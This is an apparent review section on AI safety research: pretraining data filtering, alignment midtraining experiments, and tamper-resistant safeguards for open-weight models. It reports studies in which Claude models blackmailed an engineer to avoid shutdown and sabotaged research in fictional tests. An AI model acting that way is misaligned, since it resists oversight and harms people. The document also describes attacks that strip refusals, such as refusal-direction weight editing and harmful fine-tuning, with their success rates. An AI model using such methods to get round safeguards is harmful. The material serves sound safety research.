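Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered versions on 1,172 of the biology questions for 293 updates, then tested them on 100 held-out questions. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. Before fine-tuning, an altered form has different weights from the original but gives the same answers.

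| Model | Form of the weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Altered to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Altered to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Changing the form of the weights removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions and made the unfiltered model learn like a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance results are artefacts of how the weights represent the model, and that safety pretraining may add little or no resistance.

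Accuracy on training questions can rise through memorisation, so the held-out questions are the better test of whether the model has regained knowledge. On those, the altered filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With three runs and 100 questions, that difference may be due to chance, but the experiment does not show that the gap has closed.

The comparison also alters only the filtered model to learn faster. By the paper's reasoning, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning form an attacker can reach, so a fair comparison would use that form of each model. If the unfiltered model also learned faster when altered, the advantage of filtering might return. An attack of 293 updates on multiple-choice questions is far shorter than one of 10,000 steps on relevant text. The paper's analysis of learning speed applies to plain gradient descent, and other training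 methods may behave differently.

The theoretical point is stronger than the experimental one. Showing that a model doesn't know something now doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to learn it. Filtering may still make an attack harder in practice, but measuring how much harder would require letting the attacker choose both the training method and the form of the weights.

### Order without a change in amount

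Rosati and colleagues also prove a theorem about training order, which the elasticity theorem leaves out. Their model has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at zero and is also its output. It trains on one harmful example with the label $Y$, either 1 or −1, and on many safe examples with the label 0. With squared error and a learning rate of $\eta$, if $m$ safe examples follow the harmful one, the final weight is

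$$\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^m\,Y, \qquad \text{so for } \eta = 0.5,\quad \theta = 0.5\,Y \text{ when } m = 0 \text{ and } \theta \approx 0.0005\,Y \text{ when } m = 10.$$

The sign of $\theta$ gives $Y$ in both cases, so the weight contains the same information about the harmful example. But relearning takes longer when the harmful example came earlier, even though both cases use the same data in the same amounts. With a learning rate of 0.1, fine-tuning takes 12 steps to bring the loss below 0.01 when $m = 0$ and 19 steps when $m = 10$.

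In a small experiment with a similar result, Rosati and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on general text and inserted a fixed block of training on another task at different points. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task. When the block was near the end, the model relearned to classify news articles much faster, but the effect was smaller for generating text from structured data.

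The same arithmetic applies if the single example teaches safety and the others teach something unrelated that pulls the weight back to zero. A safety example seen early and never repeated would have less influence on the finished model than one seen at the end. This may be one reason to include safety data throughout pretraining, as Maini and colleagues did, rather than only at the beginning.

The theorem does not support the idea that behaviour learned late is fragile because it was learned late. Each further update shrinks what remains of an example's effect by the same fraction, whenever the model learned it, and more of a late example's effect remains when those updates begin. Real networks are more complicated, because different data change different weights and early learning can shape what the model learns next. If safety data work better in pretraining than afterwards, the reason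 is more likely to be that they shape later learning, or that they are repeated, than simply that they come early.

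## Training on alignment documents between pretraining and post-training

Developers can train an existing base model on documents about how an AI system should act and why, before training it on any conversations. Researchers call this alignment midtraining, and it is a cheaper alternative to changing the pretraining data.

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) write a short specification of the rules an AI should follow. A language model then plans documents covering 36 subject areas and 68 formats, such as manuals, audit reports, newspaper articles and email threads. Other models write and revise the documents, and a judge model rejects any that state a rule wrongly or add a new one. The base model trains on an equal mix of accepted documents and ordinary text, using the same method as in pretraining. It learns to answer users only after this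 stage.

### Falling back on pretraining

Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation a model will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that where safety training gives no guidance, a model acts the way pretraining led it to expect an AI to act.

Kutasov and colleagues developed this hypothesis to explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety data for those models consisted of conversations without tools, but in the test the model reads emails and acts on its own. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories often go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That fits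 the hypothesis, because safety training had shaped the Claude character specifically. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude.

The broader view behind the hypothesis comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and villains, and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Taken literally, this is Bayes' rule. For two possible characters $A$ and $B$, and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$,

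$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Pretraining sets the first ratio on the right, and alignment midtraining tries to change it. The product is what post-training adds.

This account explains emergent misalignment well. A model trained to write insecure code that nobody requested may start expressing a wish to harm people, because malicious characters are more likely to write such code. The same training does not have this effect when the prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it is then a sign of obedience rather than malice.

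Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that is closer to alignment midtraining, in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Descriptions alone can therefore change behaviour, at least for something as simple as the choice of language.

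Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. They also warn that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Refusal is difficult for the account to explain because post-training seems to build most of the refusal direction in Olmo 3. So even if post-training selects a cautious character that the model had already learned, it also has to build the mechanism that makes the model refuse.

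### Documents that change what examples teach

If a model can learn what kind of character it is from documents, those documents might also change what it learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (a model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave). In one experiment, they trained some models on documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and others on documents that linked it to America. They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning in favour of cream cheese, to see whether the models would come to favour affordable things or American things more generally.

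Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment on six open models. Documents about America could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese examples, so they measured the interaction between the two kinds of training:

$$I = (T_{11} - T_{01}) - (T_{10} - T_{00})$$

Here $T$ is the strength of the trait. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents, and the second is 1 if it trained on the cheese examples. A positive $I$ means the documents had more effect when the model also trained on the examples. Of 12 estimates, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The largest was 0.20, for affordability in Mistral's Nemo model, which showed no such effect for America. Documents can evidently change what a model learns from examples, but not reliably in models of this size.

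Li, Wichers and colleagues' main safety comparison gave a larger effect. They used fictional dilemmas like the blackmail test and compared fine-tuning on about 10,000 good responses with the same fine-tuning after training on documents about the specification. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour, as Baines and colleagues quote them:

| Model | Ordinary instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuning on good responses | Documents, then fine-tuning |
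|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured a misbehaviour rate of 3% instead of 5% for Qwen2.5, so its large improvement is reliable. For Qwen3, they measured 14% without the documents and 11% with them. Fine-tuning had already prevented most of that model's misbehaviour, so there was little left for the documents to prevent.

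### From 65% to 19% at Anthropic

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried the method on the company's own models. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, then on a small set of general conversations. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. The model had not simply learned how to respond to the blackmail test, because the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

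Training on demonstrations from situations like the tests worked less well. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Replies that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Kutasov and colleagues matched that last result with far less data, using conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit than the models trained on situations like the tests. This training used conversations rather than documents, but the results support the idea that explaining the reasons for good behaviour makes it generalise further.

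The next experiment asked whether the benefit would survive reinforcement learning. It began from four snapshots of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class:

1. A baseline trained only on general conversations and agent tasks.
2. A model trained on constitution documents and then on the same general data.
3. A model trained on constitution documents and then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour.
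4. A model trained on constitution documents and then on answers to questions about its own values.

The models trained on documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, and their alignment scores continued to improve. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training reinforce each other.

However, this reinforcement learning used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents describe. The experiment shows that the effect survives training that reinforces it, but does not test whether it survives unrelated training, such as maths, or training that rewards the opposite behaviour.

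The same limitation weakens part of Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail. They take the baseline's improvement during reinforcement learning as evidence that training for capabilities had not caused the blackmail. But that run did not include the capability tasks, so it can't show what effect those tasks have.

### Later training on something else

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides part of the missing test. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and trained two copies of it on 340 million tokens of documents published by Tice and colleagues. One copy was trained on documents about aligned AI and the other on documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained in maths, coding and reasoning through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety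 training.

After that, the documents had clear effects only on multiple-choice questions about situations like those they described. On these questions, as expected, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst. On five of seven chat tests, including an honesty test that checks for deception in replies to real ChatGPT conversations, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. The exceptions were a blackmail test, where the aligned documents worked better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the misaligned ones did. On tests of the models as agents, neither kind of document changed the average score significantly.

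Surprisingly, models trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as good as those of models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the topic more prominent to the model. If so, comparing a model trained on aligned documents with only a no-document model would overstate the value of the documents' good examples.

OpenAI's results do not directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the model had no later examples of good behaviour for the documents to support. Its documents also described AIs choosing between two actions in fictional scenarios, whereas Anthropic's described a whole character. Still, ordinary reasoning training left little difference between the models in realistic tests.

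Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested survival under ordinary instruction tuning. They chose compassion for animals because few developers train for it, and compared documents with chat examples on the same theme. Their main comparison started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the documents came later than in true midtraining. These are the scores on a test of moral reasoning about animals:

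| Ordinary instruction examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on chat examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage disappeared within 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, partly because the model trained on chat examples improved. The table therefore shows that the documents lost their advantage over chat data, not that they had no lasting effect. The initial comparison was also uneven, because one model learned from about 5.1 million tokens of documents and the other from only 0.2 million tokens of chat replies.

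In another experiment, which started from the base model, ordinary supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores but reinforcement learning did not. This fits evidence that reinforcement learning generally causes less forgetting. The documents also worked better when they linked compassion to AI assistants than when they discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI, as the persona account would predict.

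### A few conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues designed a test in which later training opposes the documents. They invented a world where AI clerks assign sea voyages to trading crews. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter that doesn't mention cost. Under the charter, a crew must have enough skill, have made fewer than three voyages that week and hold any specialty the voyage requires. Among qualifying crews, priority goes to the one with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Another set describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit.

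The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters. It trained on 190 million tokens of these documents (four passes over 47.5 million), and then on ordinary instructions. Next it learned the task from 8,192 examples. In the ambiguous version, the crew that the charter favours is always also the cheapest, so you can't tell from the examples why the clerk chose it. In the conflicting version, the researchers replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favour only one of the two motives.

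The test then used voyages for which the charter and profit favour different crews. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew:

| Midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter | All favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% | 98% |
| Ordinary text | 37% | 5% | 77% | 98% |
| Profit documents | 5% | 0% | 38% | 92% |

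After training on ambiguous examples, the model's behaviour depended largely on the documents. But when 164 examples favoured profit, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. Increasing its midtraining to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, kept no advantage from the charter documents, following the charter 5% of the time after training on them and 10% after training on ordinary text.

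The effect was weaker in the other direction. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose profit more often than it followed the charter (46% against 38%). This conflicts with Baines and colleagues' claim that conflicting examples reverse the preference in either direction.

Token counts are a misleading way to compare the 190 million tokens of documents with the 164 conflicting examples. The paper gives three totals for the examples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each example has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so 164 of them must have at least 49,200, which rules out 45,000. The 80,000 figure best fits a single pass, at about 490 tokens per example, and the 180,000 figure may count both passes over the data. The model learned only from the clerk's answers, which make up about 2% of the text, or around 1,600 tokens if the total is 80,000.

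The figure of two per cent also understates the opposition. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit.

The persona account would predict this result, because a prior expectation can determine which persona the model learns from ambiguous examples and still be quickly outweighed by direct evidence. Suppose the documents make a charter-following clerk 1,000 times as likely as a profit-seeking one. Ambiguous examples leave that ratio unchanged. If each conflicting example is twice as likely to come from a profit-seeker, ten of them are enough to cancel the documents' effect, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

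Another result fits less well. Most of the documents' benefit disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, even though the opposing evidence should have roughly cancelled out and left the documents to determine the model's behaviour. The model may have inferred that the clerk had no consistent motive, or it may have learned to choose crews without modelling a character.

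Baines and colleagues also repeated Li, Wichers and colleagues' safety experiment with some responses that violated the specification. This is the rate of misaligned behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Responses that violate the specification | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

The documents still helped considerably when 2% of the examples were bad, but they did not make the model less sensitive to bad examples. Misbehaviour rose by 25 percentage points with the documents and by 21 without them. At 20% bad examples, the model with midtraining misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B was more robust and did not return to that level until 80% of the examples were bad.

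The documents' effect probably persisted better here than in the shipping test because the other 98% of responses showed the desired behaviour instead of being ambiguous. Li, Wichers and colleagues had reported a more robust effect, but in the chart they based this on, the model trained on the documents starts with a misalignment rate of about 50%, while their main result for the same condition is 5%. The higher starting rate leaves less room for the model to get worse.

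### Endorsing rules without following them

The conflicting examples changed how the charter-trained model behaved but barely changed its answers about the charter. Baines and colleagues compared the version that followed the charter 90% of the time with the one that did so 13% of the time. The two scored about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the clauses and listed the rules about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew. They also stated similar preferences between following a rule and making a profit. An evaluator who only interviewed the two models could easily conclude that they had the same values.

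Kutasov and colleagues found a closer link between stated values and behaviour. Among their experimental models, those that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also blackmailed less often. But after the documents, those models had trained on a small set of general conversations that weren't designed to counteract what the documents taught. Stated values may be a useful guide to behaviour until later training changes one without the other.

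This resembles how benign fine-tuning can affect refusal, where the model still recognises harm but that recognition influences its behaviour less. The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. Before them, it followed the charter about equally often regardless of how much more the charter's crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less often as the extra cost rose, so the charter still had some influence.

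### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Midtraining is attractive mainly because the documents might teach models behaviour that later examples never show. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that always followed the charter, though only five of its seven clauses ever affected the choice. The other two clauses appeared only in the documents.

GLM-4.5-Air followed the two undemonstrated clauses 53% of the time with midtraining on the alignment documents and 19% without it. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% with midtraining and 26% without. Both models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly with or without midtraining.

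Some of that gain came from worked examples in the documents, such as a memo that applies the rule for ties to four named crews. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions of the two clauses, the gain shrank. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B with ambiguous fine-tuning, documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but descriptions alone raised it only to 37%. This limits the method's usefulness for teaching behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate.

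A second setting gave an even weaker result. The documents described "Python 4", an invented programming language in which lines end with two semicolons and there is a third truth value called Perhaps. Fine-tuning demonstrated four of its unusual rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, models used the demonstrated rules more and the others less. The examples may have taught the models that Python 4 code doesn't normally use the omitted rules. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning and a model that could reason before answering, use of the undemonstrated rules rose, but only to about 20%, compared with over 70% for the demonstrated ones.

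### Reinforcement learning on an ambiguous task

Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence in the shipping test, even though no example opposed the charter. For this experiment, Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to Google's instruction-tuned version. They then trained the combined model on the ambiguous voyages, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

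After supervised fine-tuning, the model with charter documents followed the charter more often than the control, by 34 percentage points according to the paper's text and 20 according to its full results. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's. On ambiguous voyages either motive earns the reward, so the models may have learned the simpler rule.

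Letting the model reason before answering preserved more of the effect, which declined only slightly during training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it had seen only in midtraining, but still chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

This is a harder test than the one at Anthropic, where the rewards supported the documents, but it is also more artificial. Most conditions had only one training run per model, the clerk usually gave one-line answers, and the models received a tenth as much ordinary instruction training as Olmo 3. The charter was an invented procedure with no support elsewhere in pretraining, whereas Claude's constitution draws on ideas about honesty and harm that appear throughout human writing. The effects of documents that reinforce familiar values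 may therefore last longer than those of documents about shipping rules, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

The documents also seem to affect refusal much less than the behaviour they describe. GLM-4.5-Air refused unsafe requests about as often after midtraining on either set of shipping documents as it had before, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in resistance to jailbreaks. A developer who wants durable refusals would probably need documents about refusing, and would still have to test whether those refusals survive training on helpful answers.

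Anthropic continues to train its models on documents about the constitution, but its researchers do not regard narrow generalisation as a solved problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing alignment training in general and did not single out midtraining as the cause, but the update came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, from the company that reported the best results with midtraining.

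## Attempts to make safety load-bearing

A developer who cannot make refusals last might try to make them load-bearing, so that anyone who removes them also loses a capability they want. This would matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that monitoring and access controls are no use once the weights are public, so any protection has to be in the weights.

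A safeguard that is slow to remove is still not load-bearing if longer training removes it and leaves the model fully capable. A safeguard that makes the model worse for everyone is not load-bearing either, because removing it causes no additional loss of capability.

### Measuring the cost of removal

One way to measure this is the capability lost per point of refusal removed:

$$\rho = \frac{C_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

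Here $C$ is the score on a capability the remover wants to keep and $A$ is the attack success rate, both in percentage points. If $\rho$ is near 0, refusals can be removed with almost no loss of capability. If it is 1, each point of refusal removed lowers capability by a point. Since a remover will choose the method that loses the least capability, the relevant value is the lowest $\rho$ among methods that remove most of the refusals. Methods that barely affect refusal should not count, because dividing by a tiny change makes $\rho$ meaningless.

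Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, provide figures for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a safeguard called SEAM, which is supposed to make a model lose its abilities under harmful training. They edited the weights to remove a refusal direction, without any training. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%. A single edit raised attack success from 2% to 58% on one set of harmful requests and from 0% to 84% on another, so

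$$\rho = \frac{1.5}{56} \approx 0.027 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho = \frac{1.5}{84} \approx 0.018.$$

At these rates, removing every refusal would lower general knowledge scores on MMLU by less than three points. These values are approximate because the MMLU scores and attack success rates may come from different edits. On a third set, HarmBench, one edit raised attack success only from 1% to 8%, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.21. But that edit removed hardly any refusals, and trying five edits raised attack success to 90%.

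SEAM lowered the model's MMLU score by five points, from 68.0%, and this affected every user even if no one tampered with the model. Removing the safeguard lowered the score by another 1.5 points, only half a point more than the ordinary model lost from the same edit.

The choice of capability also affects the result. In Reblitz-Richardson's ablations, each point of refusal removed lowered accuracy on moral judgments by about 0.08 points in Olmo 3 and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure is far higher than SEAM's, although nobody designed Llama to link refusal to moral judgment. But someone who wants harmful answers may not mind if the model gets worse at moral judgment.

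### Making harmful training damage the model

Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They looked for weights from which a model could easily learn wanted tasks but not a harmful one. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{wanted}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}(\text{attack}(\theta))$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after simulated harmful fine-tuning. In a small experiment, their method largely prevented a text classifier from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still classify their professions. Despite the name, such a model does not destroy itself. The harmful task is just harder to learn, so the method only slows an attacker down.

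Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM to do what the name promises. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(g_{\text{harm}},\, g_{\text{benign}})$$

The first term makes harmful answers less likely and the second trains refusals. In the third, $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{benign}}$ are the gradients of the loss on harmful answers and on ordinary instructions. Minimising their cosine pushes them towards opposite directions. A training step of size $\eta$ on harmful answers then changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{benign}}$. This is positive when the cosine is negative, so learning to give harmful answers makes the model worse at following ordinary instructions. For example, if both gradients have length 1, the cosine is −0.5 and $\eta$ is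 0.1, the ordinary loss rises by about 0.05.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples at five strengths, with 20 runs at each. A classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it was about 51 before the attacks.

| Attack strength | Ordinary model, harmfulness | Ordinary model, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
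|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model became harmful and kept its abilities, while the SEAM model collapsed under strong attacks. The collapse disappeared without the third term, so the opposing gradients seem to cause it.

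The collapse did not happen in every test. When harmful examples made up 20% of otherwise ordinary data, the SEAM model's harmfulness reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the ordinary model, and its ability stayed at 50.8. Wang and colleagues call this graceful degradation, although the model's ability barely degraded. SEAM resisted this attack without disabling the model.

In Wang and colleagues' main test, SEAM meets the definition for one route, heavy fine-tuning on harmful data. But Kuo and colleagues avoided this fine-tuning by editing the weights, which was easy and required few resources. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Changing the model's prompts or internal activations, without any training, substantially increased harmful responses.

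SEAM also gave little protection against harmful fine-tuning when Kuo and colleagues trained it on different data. Attack success afterwards was 73.4%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. The trap seems to have failed in this case, because a model that had collapsed into incoherent text would probably have scored lower.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took up the other part of Henderson and colleagues' idea, simulating an attack during training. Their method, TAR, repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well. The objective is

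$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The second term preserves ordinary abilities. It combines the usual language-modelling loss with a penalty for changing the activations on ordinary text.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but stayed low later, so an attacker who kept training would still succeed. To restrict dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which worked throughout the simulated attack. For refusal, they trained the attacked model to prefer refusals to harmful answers.

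In tests against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, TAR reportedly resisted hundreds of training steps, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. That result concerns dangerous knowledge. The reported benefit for refusal was marginal, according to Qi, Wei and colleagues.

TAR is designed to withstand an attacker with a limited budget until that budget runs out. It does not aim to make safety load-bearing, since nothing in its objective makes the model lose a capability if the attack succeeds.

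Simulating one kind of attack during training may also give little protection against another. Kuo and colleagues developed a training method that simulates their own weight-editing attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but left the success rate of harmful fine-tuning unchanged. Combining it with TAR brought the rates to 67% for weight editing and 43% for harmful fine-tuning, both still much too high for a public release to rely on this protection.

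### Tying the recognition of harm to refusal

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed, starts from their finding that jailbreaks can suppress a model's harm signal or its refusal signal separately. It trains the model to activate both on harmful prompts. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the model's activations with the harm and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

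$$\mathcal{L}_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m = 0.5$. The loss falls to zero once both similarities reach 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive similarity. HARC applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because signs of harm sometimes appear only as the model writes. A further term keeps its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

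Across four types of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. General ability stayed the same, and both models refused fewer harmless requests. The training worked less well against jailbreaks that disguise the request as code. In Llama, their success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, probably because these prompts activate neither direction enough for the training to strengthen it.

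"Coupling" is a slightly strong word for this loss, because its two terms are separate and a model could satisfy both without one signal causing the other. Chua and colleagues say that the coupling arises indirectly during training, and the two directions did move closer together in the trained layers.

Even a perfect coupling would make refusal depend on recognising harm, without making any useful capability depend on refusal. In the toy model of refusal, the coupling corresponds to a larger $a$, which later training can lower again. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a HARC model on harmful data, about 160 examples returned it to its original behaviour, roughly as many as it takes to undo ordinary refusal training. HARC resists jailbreaks well, as it was built to do, but it doesn't make refusal load-bearing or slow its removal much.

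### Making the tampered model unreliable

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to control what the model does afterwards. The released model refuses hazardous requests as usual. Once someone removes the refusals, it gives fluent answers with a critical mistake in many of them. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoy}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

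so the model learns false answers only in its simulated tampered state.

Training can make a model show a behaviour mainly after it has been tampered with. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase, either normally or under simulated tampering. The normally trained model wrote the phrase in 78% of replies before tampering and 0.1% afterwards. The model trained under simulated tampering wrote it in 0.6% of replies before tampering and almost 100% afterwards.

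The method met its targets in seven of eight models. In those seven, an AI judge found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of the tampered models' hazardous answers, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in tampered models without the defence. Attackers could recover some correct information by comparing many answers to the same question. Comparing 64 answers per prompt yielded a complete procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and many more on Qwen3.5-27B.

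This comes closest to the definition, since someone who removes refusals to get accurate hazardous answers loses much of the model's ability to give them. The loss is still narrow, because the method aims to preserve ordinary abilities. $\rho$ calculated from general knowledge or maths should therefore be close to zero, and someone who removes refusals for any other purpose may lose nothing.

It also makes refusal conflict with honesty, because the tampered model has learned to state falsehoods confidently. False instructions can also be dangerous, and Russinovich says safe deployment would need stronger supervision of their content than the paper establishes.

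### How the safeguards did in independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR on its main task, restricting knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a multiple-choice test of related expert knowledge, on which the protected model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. In the original evaluation, two of three fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times with the data in different random orders, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. They traced much of the apparent resistance to huge gradients in the first few updates, which disrupted the attack's training but left the knowledge in the model.

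Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a safeguard that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. In the original evaluation, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. At two of the learning rates they tested, the worst of five runs made the model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR also damaged abilities that it should have left alone. These are scores for Llama-3-8B before and after TAR, with no attack:

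| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The protected model often gave nonsensical answers, even to questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also answered more harmful requests than before, so a safeguard against one kind of danger had weakened ordinary refusal. Its lower TruthfulQA score suggests that it may also have become less honest, though nonsensical answers would lower a model's score on almost any test.

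In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and attack, they searched for the settings that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than 10% of its starting value. This is almost a direct test of whether safety is load-bearing, because if it were, no attack could make a model harmful while staying within that limit.

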